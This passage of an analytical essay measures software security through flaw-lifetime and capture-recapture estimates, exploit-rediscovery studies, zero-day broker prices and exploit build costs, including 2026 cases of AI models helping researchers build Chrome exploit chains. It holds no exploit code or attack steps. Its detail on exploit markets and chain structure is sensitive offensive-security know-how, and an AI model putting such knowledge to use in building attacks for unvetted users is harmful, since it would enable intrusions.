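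One hopeful finding was that flawed code was younger on average than code in general, and in some projects, including Chromium, the gap was widening. The researchers suggest that old parts of a program may mature, so that most of the remaining flaws are in newer code. This assumes that people search old code about as hard as very old code, which the researchers believe but did not measure.

Their fuzzing results are a reason to be cautious about calling any code mature. They expected the lifetimes of memory errors to rise and then fall after modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016, because the fuzzers would first uncover many old errors and then catch new ones quickly. They saw no such pattern in the Linux kernel. People who had already fuzzed the kernel's USB code in 2017 found another batch of flaws there in 2019, and other researchers then found more with a different method. Two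 of the five longest-lived flaws with a known origin were in USB code, and each had been in the kernel for more than 13 years.

Flaw lifetimes can also give a rough estimate of the number of undiscovered flaws. A hospital that admits 100 patients a day and keeps each for four days has about 400 patients at any time. Similarly, if searchers find 100 flaws a year in a program, and those flaws have been there for four years on average, the program contains about 400 flaws that someone will eventually find. The estimate holds only if programmers add flaws about as fast as searchers remove them. It also leaves out flaws that nobody would have found with existing methods. An estimate made for Firefox in 2025 would probably have missed many of the bugs that AI models helped to find the next spring.

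### What two searches can tell

A different method needs no dates. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Two independent searches for flaws can be used the same way.

Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a program and a second team, working independently, finds 50, with six flaws on both lists. The first team found 6/50, or 12 percent, of the second team's flaws. If those 50 are a representative sample of all the flaws in the program, the first team found about 12 percent of the total, which is therefore estimated at 60 / 0.12 = 500. The teams have found 104 different flaws between them, so about 396 remain undiscovered.

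The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would have been 1,000 with three flaws in common and 300 with ten. Neither overlap would be surprising when the expected overlap is only six.

Shared tools are a more serious problem, because larger searches don't correct the error they cause. Suppose the program has 500 flaws, but both teams use the same fuzzer, and it can reach only 100 of them. If the teams find 60 and 50 of those 100, about 30 should appear on both lists by chance. The estimate is then 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is correct for the flaws the fuzzer can reach but misses the other 400. Even without shared tools, both teams will tend to find the easy flaws first, which also makes the estimate too low. If the teams divide the work, the estimate can instead be too high. For example, if one team reads only the network code and the other only the graphics code, they will have no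 flaws in common, and the formula divides by zero.

In a 2004 mailing list debate about Rescorla's paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla agreed that independent rediscovery needed more study.

A well-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within a few days of each other in 2014. Two unrelated searches would be unlikely to find the same flaw so close together, so similar methods or a shared interest in the same code probably led both to it. Taking the double discovery as a sign that OpenSSL had few flaws left would have been too optimistic, since the OpenSSL flaws in the later study by Alexopoulos and colleagues had survived for about seven years on average.

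Shared tools probably became a bigger problem in 2026, when many companies began to search their code with the same few AI models. Two companies that run the same model on the same library will tend to find the same flaws, no matter how many others the library contains.

### How often people find the same flaw twice

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery and got quite different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by Ablon and Bogart for the think tank RAND, examined zero-day exploits that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws later became public. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87 percent of a given stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7 percent after a year, and 40 percent after 14 years.

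Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used developers' own records to measure how often flaws were rediscovered. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, and except for OpenSSL they included only flaws of high or critical severity. Across the whole dataset, 12.7 percent of flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android, but in OpenSSL only 2 of 57 flaws were rediscovered.

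The studies' results differ by more than the rediscovery rates of 12.7 and 5.7 percent suggest. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome came within a month of the first report, so at least 6.5 percent of Chrome's flaws had been found again by then. Ablon and Bogart's rate was less than a seventh of that, even after three months.

Herr and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data and method. The RAND figures come from one group's collection, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls small and possibly unusual. An exploit builder may also choose flaws that other people are unlikely to notice. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public, so its figures would miss a rediscovery by a spy agency that kept the flaw secret. The people in the developers' records, by contrast, were reporting flaws in the same few products, often for the same rewards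 and with similar tools.

One of the finders in Chrome's records could be Google's own fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz. The first version of the study mistakenly included flaws that ClusterFuzz alone had reported twice, and Herr and colleagues later removed them. They kept flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found, even if the outsider also used a fuzzer. This made sense because they wanted to judge whether an attacker might find a flaw that someone already knew about, and attackers can run fuzzers too. But these overlaps make an estimate of the stock of undiscovered flaws too low.

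By Rescorla's reasoning, if all flaws are equally easy to find, the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw cannot be higher than the fraction of all flaws that searchers find. Chrome's rediscovery rate of 10.8 percent would then mean that the 1,798 known flaws were at least 10.8 percent of the total, so Chrome had at most about 16,600 severe flaws over the eight years of data. But nobody knows what proportion of the double discoveries shared fuzzers caused, and if it was half, the limit would be about twice as high.

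The RAND rate may be the more useful one here because it can serve as an estimate of the fraction of existing flaws that searchers find in a year, which published counts don't provide. The private group's flaws are like the marked fish, and the flaws that everyone else publishes are like the second catch. If outsiders find 5.7 percent of the group's flaws in a year, they may be finding about 5.7 percent of all comparable flaws. A program in which they find 100 flaws a year would then contain about 1,750.

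The estimate from lifetimes for the same 100 finds was 400. The two studies looked at different software, but the lifetime method can also be expected to give a lower number, because Alexopoulos and colleagues could measure only flaws that someone had found and fixed, while the RAND sample included many that nobody outside the group had found by 2016. However, if the group preferred obscure flaws, 1,750 is too high. An estimate that might be wrong by a factor of four can't show whether the stock shrank by a third in a decade, unless its errors stay the same over time.

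At least one exploit seller disputes even RAND's basic figures. RAND's Ablon and Bogart put the average life of a zero-day, from private discovery to public disclosure, at 6.9 years. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. He added that the industry had grown every year and that patches and disclosures had become much more common in the previous five years. Both estimates may be accurate for the collections of exploits they describe.

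### The share of one kind of flaw

Tracking a particular mistake's share of all the flaws found may be enough to show whether programmers have stopped making it, without an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, are an obvious candidate because some programming languages prevent most of them.

Suppose a phone's operating system has 1,000 memory-safety flaws and 1,000 others, and searchers find 10 percent of each in a year. They report 100 of each kind, so the memory-safety share is 50 percent. Some years later, after the developers have rewritten much of the code in a safer language, the system has 500 memory-safety flaws and still has 1,000 others. Scrutiny has doubled, so searchers now find 20 percent of each and report 100 memory-safety flaws and 200 others. The number of memory-safety flaws reported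 is the same as before, even though the number in the system has halved. Their share of reports has fallen to a third, which matches their actual share of the flaws. Doubling the scrutiny doubled the reports of both kinds, so it did not affect the share.

This works only if searchers divide their effort among the kinds of flaw in the same way each year. If the developers had rewritten no code, and a new AI tool had made searchers twice as good at finding logic errors but no better at finding memory errors, searchers would again report 100 memory-safety flaws and 200 others. The memory-safety share would fall to a third, as before, even though the software still had all of those flaws.

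Alexopoulos and colleagues offer some evidence that search effort used to be spread fairly evenly across kinds of flaw. If searchers found memory errors much faster than other mistakes, those errors should have spent less time in the code. Across all 11 projects, lifetimes did differ between kinds of flaw, but mostly because the projects had different mixtures of flaws. The researchers found no statistically significant difference within Linux, Chromium or Firefox individually. Their data end in 2020, however, and the AI tools of 2026 may well be better at finding some kinds of flaw than others.

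Even if every kind of flaw gets equal scrutiny, one kind's share can fall because the number of other flaws grew. This may partly explain why use-after-free flaws became a smaller share of Microsoft's memory-safety flaws. If the phone's developers had kept all 1,000 memory-safety flaws and added 1,000 flaws of other kinds, the share would also have fallen from a half to a third. The share alone isn't enough to distinguish this from real progress without knowing whether the number of other flaws had grown.

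## What do the prices paid for zero-day exploits show?

People use exploit prices to track how hard flaws are to exploit, rather than how many there are. In 2012 *Forbes* put the market rate for an iPhone exploit at $100,000 to $250,000, and in 2024 a broker called Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for one. If price measured difficulty, iPhones would have become at least 28 times harder to break into in twelve years.

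Exploit prices could plausibly indicate how hard software is to exploit, since a buyer who overpays loses money. Tsyrklevich (2015), who studied leaked emails from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, thought exploit markets allow unique comparisons of how hard different programs are to exploit. But he warned that these comparisons need care, because sellers gain by quoting high prices and buyers sometimes negotiate badly or choose a poor exploit.

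### What a broker buys

The researcher who found the router flaw sold her exploit through a broker because she had no contacts in any intelligence agency. The Atlantic Council's study of brokers, *Mythical Beasts* (2026), found that some are one-person businesses that depend on personal relationships. Brokers usually take a commission of around 15 to 17 percent, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices that also reproduces the *Forbes* figures. Lawfare notes that many agencies have a legitimate interest in these tools but lack the size, skills or focus to build their own.

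Buyers want a tool that works. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the highest prices go to exploit chains that work remotely, need no action by the victim (a "zero-click" attack), escape the restricted area an app runs in, keep their access to the device, and are reliable and hard to detect. A "one-click" chain, which needs the victim to open a link, usually costs less. SecurityWeek reports that Crowdfense considers only fully functional exploits and prices partial chains in proportion.

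Buyers also pay for exclusivity. In 2024 someone on a criminal forum offered an exploit for Fortinet's remote-access software for half a bitcoin, or the same exploit for one bitcoin if the buyer wanted exclusive access. An owner who doesn't know who else has an exploit has a reason to use it quickly, before someone else's attack reveals it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* calls this "use it or lose it" behaviour.

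Payment often comes in instalments. In 2013 Hacking Team agreed to pay the Russian developer Vitaliy Toropov $45,000 for an exploit for Flash, a browser add-on, with half at the start and the rest in two monthly payments. Under such a contract, the buyer can stop paying if a patch makes the exploit useless before the last payment, so the seller bears part of that risk. The researcher Max Smeets told Tech Monitor that leaked emails appear to show that Hacking Team could also cancel payments if someone discovered the exploit in use elsewhere. The seller may therefore receive less than the agreed price.

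### List prices and actual payments

Most published figures are list prices, the most a broker says it will pay for the best exploit of a given type. Mark Dowd, an exploit developer who has sold to governments, recalled on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that he once put Zerodium's Android price on a slide and stressed the words "up to". According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, brokers have typically paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. A high maximum attracts researchers and press coverage, and the broker pays nothing until someone offers an exploit that qualifies.

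Actual payments are much harder to find, and the known ones come mostly from leaks, court cases and sellers who disclosed them. The price of an exploit depends heavily on the particular deal, and can change while the software's security stays the same. Hacking Team bargained an exploit for Adobe's document reader down from $100,000 to $80,500, and one for Windows from $150,000 to $95,000. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling an exploit for a single Linux flaw. One US agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then bought it for $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000 for it.

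Bug bounties are lower than brokers' prices because the developer is paying to fix the flaw, while a broker's customer is paying for secret access for as long as it lasts. ForkLog reports that Google's record bounty as of 2022 was $605,000, for an Android exploit chain that used five flaws. By then, the broker Zerodium was advertising up to $2.5 million for an Android chain. A researcher may still prefer the bounty because they don't have to worry about who will use the exploit.

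Criminal forums list asking prices for less advanced exploits. In more than 20 listings from 2023 and 2024, Kaspersky found an average asking price of about $100,000 for remote code execution exploits, which let an attacker run their own instructions on a distant machine. Exploits for privilege escalation, which turns limited access to a machine into fuller control, averaged about $60,000. Some offers on these forums are fake or incomplete, as SecurityBrief UK notes in its account of the same research, and many deals happen in private. One seller asked for nearly $2 million for an alleged Outlook zero-day, and nobody outside the deal knows whether it worked. *Dark deals* points out that researchers publish some exploits for free to demonstrate a weakness and get developers to patch it.

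Criminals may not always pay less than legitimate buyers. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) measured prices in one criminal market and found them similar to or higher than those in legitimate vulnerability markets.

### The rise in list prices

Full phone chains have the longest public series. The figures below are advertised maximums, apart from the *Forbes* ranges.

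| Date | Source of the price | iPhone chain | Android chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | *Forbes* estimate | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000, temporarily $1 million | $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | not listed |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero (Russia) | $20 million | $20 million |
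| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

From Zerodium's first list to Crowdfense's 2024 list, the iPhone price rose 14-fold, or about 37 percent a year, and the Android price rose 50-fold, or nearly 60 percent a year, but this compares two different brokers. Crowdfense's own offers rose more slowly between 2019 and 2024, by about 18 percent a year for iPhones and about 11 percent for Android. In 2026, ForkLog found that the maximums on Crowdfense's list were the same as in 2024.

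Over the same five years, Crowdfense's announced budget for buying exploits rose from $15 million to at least $30 million, and its top price for an iPhone exploit rose from $3 million to $7 million. Harder targets may have forced it to budget more, or its customers may have had more to spend and prices followed, but we can't tell which from the price lists alone.

The most often cited academic estimate is that exploit prices rise about 44 percent a year. *Confirmed Historical Prices* credits this figure to a 2022 study of exploit brokers by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, and describes it as a measurement of the maximum prices that brokers publish. The estimate therefore shares the weaknesses of list prices, and would not reveal a growing gap between what brokers advertise and what they pay. The rate is also unsafe to extrapolate, since it would double prices in just under two years and would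 have raised Crowdfense's $7 million to $14.5 million by 2026.

Actual payments for comparable exploits need not follow the price lists. Toropov sold Hacking Team three non-exclusive Flash exploits at falling prices, from $45,000 in 2013 to $40,000 in 2014 and $39,000 in 2015. The terms were about as similar as they get in this trade, but three sales between one buyer and one seller are far too few to establish a trend.

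### Do rising prices show harder targets?

The argument for using exploit prices to measure security is that prices should rise as exploits become harder to build. If mitigations mean that a chain takes a year to build instead of a month, its developer will charge more for it. Fewer people will also be able to build one, so those people can charge more. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools*, a 2025 news report, gives this difficulty as one reason for the recent price increases, along with higher demand.

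In September 2019, Zerodium's price list offered more for an Android exploit chain than for an iPhone one for the first time. Paganini (2019) quoted the explanation that Android's security was improving with every release. But in *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), CERT-EU, the team that defends the EU institutions' computers, wrote that the higher price was "possibly" a result of Android's security improving over the iPhone's, and named the release of Android 10 as another likely cause.

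The argument leaves out what the exploit is worth to the buyer. Suppose an agency gets $200,000 worth of intelligence a month from a phone exploit and expects to use it for 12 months before someone finds and patches the flaw. The exploit is then worth $2.4 million to the agency. If the phone's maker gets better at finding flaws and delivering patches, so that exploits last only six months, the next one is worth $1.2 million. A buyer who used to pay $2 million will now refuse, so the price falls even though the phone has become more secure.

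The seller's cost sets the lower limit on the price. If building the exploit costs $600,000, the two sides can agree on any price between $600,000 and $2.4 million, depending on how many other buyers and sellers there are. A new mitigation that doubles the cost to $1.2 million may leave the price unchanged, because $2 million is still acceptable to both. If the exploit's life also halves, its value to the buyer falls to $1.2 million and the seller has no profit left. With a little more hardening, nobody would build such exploits for this buyer. That would be the best result for security, and it would appear in the price record as a gap or an outdated list price.

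The disagreement over how long exploits last therefore has a large effect on estimates of their value. At $200,000 a month, without discounting for time, an exploit with the 6.9-year average life that Ablon and Bogart found is worth $16.6 million, against $2.4 million for one that lasts a year. The value also depends on how the buyer uses the exploit. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that China's system gets more use out of an exploit by continuing to attack unpatched machines after disclosure. A patch destroys less of the exploit's value for such a buyer. US procurement puts so much weight on accuracy, trust and stealth that it favours expensive, elaborate zero-days, and prices in the American market partly reflect those preferences.

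A war can also raise prices without any change to the software. In *Russian 0day thirst traps*, grugq, a former exploit broker, makes this argument about Operation Zero, a broker that sells only to Russian customers. He notes that Android has almost 80 percent of the Ukrainian market and that more than two million people in Ukraine use the messaging app Signal every day. He concludes from the size of Operation Zero's premiums that Russia was desperate for exploits against both.

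Another possible explanation is that Western developers want extra money for the legal risk of selling to Russia. The grugq accepts that such a premium exists but doesn't think it explains these offers. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, told CPO Magazine that dealing with Operation Zero would violate sanctions, and called its $20 million offer "irrationally high". Ellis's company benefits when researchers report flaws instead of selling them to brokers, so he has a reason to make the offer sound dubious. His point about sanctions is still sound, and a price that includes compensation for a possible prison sentence is weak evidence of how secure phones are.

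### The iPhone glut of 2020

In May 2020 Zerodium announced it would stop buying certain iPhone exploits for two or three months because researchers had submitted too many. The pause covered privilege escalation, remote code execution in the Safari browser and sandbox escapes, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Expects iOS Exploit Prices to Drop as It Announces Surplus*. The company also expected prices to fall for one-click exploit chains that do not survive a restart of the phone.

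Its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, told CyberScoop that a spike in the supply of exploits for a product "means that the security level of that product is decreasing". If he was right, the price was a working indicator of security, and iPhones had become less secure.

Prices for iPhone exploits could also have fallen without any change in iPhones. Zerodium had raised its top iPhone price from $500,000 to $2 million in a little over three years, and offers of that size give researchers a good reason to drop other work and study iPhones. There were already signs of a surplus in 2019, when Vice quoted a complaint that there were so many iPhone exploits that "we're starting to refuse some of them". Crowdfense's director told Vice that many researchers were chasing the top payouts and that not all of them could deliver what intelligence agencies needed. High prices may have attracted more researchers,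 who found more flaws, which then pushed prices down. Extra scrutiny can therefore lower exploit prices even when the software hasn't changed, just as it can raise published flaw counts.

The surplus also appears to have varied by type of exploit. Zerodium's pause applied to parts of an exploit chain but not to complete zero-click attacks, which need more than a browser flaw and a sandbox escape. An index that averaged the prices of all iPhone exploits would have fallen in 2020 even if the most dangerous attacks were as scarce as before.

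Bekrar bought exploits, so telling sellers that the market was flooded and that prices would soon fall could persuade them to accept less, however secure Apple's code was. He also said that Zerodium knew of a few zero-days affecting every iPhone and iPad, but he declined to give CyberScoop any details.

### Eight exploits for $1.3 million

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the US and its closest intelligence allies. He stole eight of its exploits, sold them to the broker Operation Zero, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. *Confirmed Historical Prices* records that he got $1.3 million for the eight, or about $162,500 each. He had signed a $2 million contract with Operation Zero in December 2023, less than three months after it advertised $20 million for a phone exploit chain.

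The compilation finds that the advertised price was 124 times the average payment and calls this gap the most important data point in current price analysis. One thief's sales are too little evidence for that claim. The advertised $20 million was for a complete zero-click chain against a current phone, and the price record doesn't show that any of the eight stolen items was one. Some may have been single links in a chain, or exploits for other software. A proper comparison would need the advertised price of each item.

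Williams was also in a weak position to bargain. He couldn't openly seek rival offers for stolen exploits, and he could hardly promise exclusivity when Trenchant still had them and had its own customers to supply. If Trenchant noticed the theft, it could warn those customers or arrange for patches. An honest developer with the same exploits might have earned several times as much.

Still, the case shows that a broker could obtain professional-quality exploits for far less than its advertisements suggested. When Operation Zero announced the $20 million offer, however, its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, told SecurityWeek that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably also paying more than their public lists showed. By August 2025 he had cut his own offer to $2.5 million. An index of phone security based on his price lists would therefore have fallen by seven eighths in two years.

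### Prices in 2026

BI.ZONE, a Russian security company that watches criminal forums, said in August 2026 that exploit prices had stayed at their previous level without sharp swings, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). Prices should have dropped if the AI systems that found so many flaws that year had made exploits correspondingly easy to get. Exploits for known flaws in web applications cost $500 to $10,000. Zero-days for corporate equipment, remote code execution or privilege escalation started at $50,000 and could pass $100,000. That is close to what Kaspersky found two years earlier.

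BI.ZONE takes the stable prices as evidence of stable demand. It argues that attackers still have to go to specialists because well-known AI tools cannot yet write a finished, working exploit. This may be true of the tools that ordinary criminals had in August, but the strongest models were then available mainly to selected companies. Prices could also have stayed stable if AI made exploits cheaper to build while more attackers wanted to buy them.

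The sample also changed. Exploit sales fell from 18 percent of forum advertisements in 2025 to 13 percent in 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to the closure of large forums and a move to private channels. If sellers moved the best exploits first, prices in the remaining forum listings might have held steady while prices elsewhere changed.

BI.ZONE later studied zero-day listings from January to October and could check 70 percent of them against published flaws. Of those, 77 percent still had no public description by November, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Nearly half of the unmatched offers dated from the first half of the year. If the offers were genuine, many criminal zero-days were surviving for months despite all the new searching, which would support their prices. But an exploit that never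 existed will also never get a public description, and Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, notes that the researchers offer no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims. BI.ZONE's head of threat intelligence, whose unit monitors underground markets, concluded that companies should monitor them.

People who sell to governments expect AI to change the value of exploits mainly by shortening the time they keep working. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the name "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models already search intensively. The developer doesn't know about the flaw yet, but the buyer has to assume that someone will find it soon and that a rival may already have it. In the earlier example, a phone exploit that lasts three months instead of 12 falls in value from $2.4 million to $600,000, and it falls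 further because the buyer can't be sure no one else has it. D'Antoine expects the market for half-days to swing widely, becoming oversupplied or undersupplied very quickly.

Her firm, Margin Research, works in offensive security, and her account gives customers reasons to buy quickly and to pay more for exploits in products that few people have searched for flaws. She also gives no price series to support her opinion about where the market is going. Crowdfense's unchanged list doesn't show whether she is right, because a broker can leave an old maximum on its website while quietly refusing most offers or paying much less.

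Comparing prices for exploits of different products at the same time may be more useful than any of these series. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compared public price lists and contest prizes and concluded that exploits for edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, are significantly underpriced for the access they give. Spies want that access badly, so the low prices probably reflect poor defences, which let many people build these exploits, rather than weak demand. Trend Micro is not neutral either, because it runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws so that developers can fix them and organises the contests whose prizes the paper uses as one of its benchmarks. Organisers set prizes partly to steer what researchers work on, so a low prize for breaking a firewall may reflect the organiser's priorities as much as the firewall's defences.

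## Is it becoming harder to build a working exploit?

The price of an exploit depends on how hard it was to build and how badly the buyer wants it. Exploit cost, which excludes the buyer's demand, is the labour and computing needed to produce a working exploit for a stated target at a stated reliability, including any used on failed attempts.

Failed attempts can make up most of the cost of a working exploit. If a team spends $25,000 on each attempt to break into a phone and one attempt in five works, each working exploit costs $125,000 on average, including $100,000 for the failures. The cost also depends on the target and on how reliable the exploit must be. An exploit for last year's software may take a tenth of the work, and so may one that crashes the phone half the time.

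Exploit cost is the indicator closest to what defenders try to change. Maintainers of large programs don't expect to remove every flaw, but they can hope to make exploiting one cost an attacker more than the break-in is worth.

### Why attackers now need a chain

In the 1990s, an attacker often needed only one flaw like the one in the invented router. Programs usually put the same things in the same places in memory every time they started. They also often ran with all of the user's permissions, so an attacker who took over a program could read whatever the user could.

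Developers have since added several kinds of mitigation. Besides shuffling its memory layout, a program can protect its memory by placing a secret value next to important data and stopping if that value changes, which suggests an overflow. Other mitigations isolate parts of a program from each other. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) explains that Chrome runs the code of web pages inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that keep a hacked page away from the rest of the computer. Newer processors add hardware checks, for example on whether a program is jumping to a permitted location.

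An attacker needs further flaws to get past these mitigations. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* gives the example of Discord, a chat app that contains its own copy of Chrome. Discord ran its main window without the outer sandbox, so two flaws were enough to take over the computer. An attacker would have needed a third in apps that kept the sandbox.

Chains are also less reliable and harder to maintain. If each of three links works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works 73 percent of the time. If each flaw has a 10 percent chance of being fixed in any month, a single-flaw exploit has a 53 percent chance of surviving for six months, while a three-flaw chain has a 15 percent chance. An owner who wants lasting access therefore has to keep paying for new flaws to replace the ones that get fixed.

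### How long professionals took

The best direct data on how long exploits take to build come from the private group whose exploits Ablon and Bogart studied to estimate rediscovery rates. Ablon and Bogart counted the days from finding the flaw to finishing the exploit for the 159 exploits with usable dates. The median was 22 days, and 71 percent took no more than 31 days. The times ranged from 1 to 955 days. Two exploits took at least two years because the developers couldn't make them reliable.

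These are calendar days, so they can include months when a half-built exploit sat untouched until a customer wanted it. They also leave out the time spent searching for a suitable flaw, which the group didn't record. Ablon and Bogart asked other people in the trade, and one company said its searches took about a month on average. They estimated labour costs of about $30,000 per exploit, based on a month of searching, 22 days of building, and a salary of $150,000 plus 40 percent for the employer's overheads.

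That estimate leaves out equipment and failures. Another team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers finished about four exploits a year, which at the same salary comes to $52,500 per exploit. This is one team's rough estimate, but it is probably closer to the true cost because the salaries also covered work on flaws that led nowhere and exploits no customer wanted.

Mitigations seem to have changed which flaws the group used, but the time needed to build an exploit stayed about the same. Until about 2007, the group's developers mostly attacked the stack, the orderly part of memory where a program keeps track of its current tasks. Security companies responded by protecting the stack, so the developers moved to the heap, a more complicated area with fewer protections. By 2010 the heap had more protections too.

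The mitigations may have achieved little because skilled people learned to get around them as quickly as they appeared. But the data include only finished exploits, so building times could also have stayed the same while exploits came to take much more work overall. For example, a team might start ten projects and finish each in 30 days. After a new mitigation appears, it starts ten more, finishes four in 30 days each, and gives up on the other six after 90 days each. The median building time is still 30 days, but the second ten projects took 660 days and produced four exploits, or 165 days per exploit.

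Developers do give up like this. Ablon and Bogart heard that researchers who find nothing in a product hand it to a colleague, and usually shelve it after at most three months. The search, which wasn't recorded, may also have taken more work, because a developer who has to get past a mitigation often needs to find or build another exploit first. So we can't tell from the 22 days whether software became harder to exploit between 2002 and 2016.

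### What contests and bounties add

Contests and bug bounties produce public evidence that an exploit works, but they rarely record how much work it took to build. In most contests, entrants prepare their exploits in advance, so a demonstration that takes minutes may follow months of work.

A small challenge in October 2026 came closer to a timed test. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* (2026) reports that the organiser offered bitcoin to anyone who could break into a server with two recently announced flaws in PHP. Someone claimed the prize, by then worth $2,021, after about 19 hours. However, the PHP developers had released fixes three days before the challenge began, so the winner could have worked on the exploit for much longer than 19 hours. Nobody knows how many others tried and failed.

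Bounties can suggest an upper limit on the cost of building an exploit, since researchers who keep claiming them presumably expect to spend less than they earn. Xakep's *ИБ-специалист получил 250 000 долларов за уязвимость обхода песочницы в Chrome* (2025) reports that Google paid $250,000 in 2025 for a single flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox. The researcher's exploit worked 70 to 80 percent of the time. In 2026, Google offered at most $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit chain. The security firm XBOW received the first award of that size under rules introduced in April, according to IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* (2026).

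So a whole chain now earns what one link earned a year earlier, which might mean that chains have become much easier to build. But Google decides what it pays, and it had other reasons to change its rules. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by March 2026 outsiders had already sent Google more Chrome bug reports than in all of 2025. Google responded by steering them towards bugs that its own tools were less likely to find. Like the RAND data, bounty records also leave out people who gave up, because they don't file reports.

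### Cost for which attacker?

An exploit's cost also depends on who builds it. For a team with the skills and tools of 2016, the cost of building an exploit for today's phone changes only when the phone does, so it measures how well the phone's developers are doing. A hospital needs to know what the exploit costs a team with the best tools of 2026, because its attackers won't limit themselves to the tools of 2016.

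These measures of effort can move in opposite directions. If a chain used to take the 2016 team ten person-months and new mitigations raise that to 30, the phone is three times as hard to exploit. If AI tools then let a modern team do the work in a tenth of the time, the same chain takes that team three person-months, which is less than the original ten even though the mitigations worked.

Most of the AI results from 2026 concern how hard it is for today's attackers to build an exploit. Early in the year, Anthropic reported that Claude had written an exploit for a browser flaw that developers had since patched. The exploit worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed, and Claude was not yet writing full exploit chains.

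In Hacktron's experiment, a researcher directed Claude Opus to build an exploit chain against Discord's copy of Chrome, which was nine major versions out of date. The work took a week, $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of the researcher's time, mostly spent getting the model unstuck. At Ablon and Bogart's salary figure, those hours would add about $2,000. The total is far below their $30,000, but Hacktron chose an old target with one sandbox missing, and an attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

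XBOW's chain was a much harder test, because it used three flaws that were unknown when the work began and crossed both of Chrome's sandboxes. The user only had to load a web page for the chain to run code on a Windows computer. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an XBOW researcher, built it between 2 and 7 August with AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The AI use cost about $40,000. He estimated that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build it.

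If that estimate is right, the older method took 24 to 36 person-months, or $420,000 to $630,000 at Ablon and Bogart's rate. That is more than Google's top award, so a researcher who built a chain for the bounty would have lost money. XBOW's six days cost about $45,000 on the same basis, roughly a tenth as much. But this compares one person's estimate for the old method with the best run of the new one, and it omits what XBOW had already spent. The company had been working on Chrome since January, and its first full chain took two months.

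The awarded chain nearly failed, too. Google turned out to already know about one of its flaws, and XBOW could replace that flaw only because it had built the exploit in swappable parts and had backups ready, according to The Hacker News. People also did much of the difficult work. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts, while the researchers chose targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* quotes Dolan-Gavitt as saying this took quite a lot of human expertise and judgement.

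Other AI-assisted projects have been slower. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026) describes a Chrome chain of five flaws that took three months of part-time work. The chain got only as far as the process that handles Chrome's graphics, so it isn't directly comparable with XBOW's. The two cases suggest that an experienced team with tools already in place can build a chain in six days, and that a newcomer with the same model would take longer.

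### Exploits for a few dollars

Some reported costs are much lower than XBOW's. Resilient Cyber reports that Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft used AI agents to find more than 100 exploitable flaws in Windows drivers in 30 days for $600, or $4 per flaw, which implies about 150 flaws. If the $600 covers only computing, the real cost could be much higher. Two researchers working full-time for those 30 days would have cost about $34,500 at Ablon and Bogart's rate, bringing the total to about $350 for each of 100 flaws, which is still very cheap.

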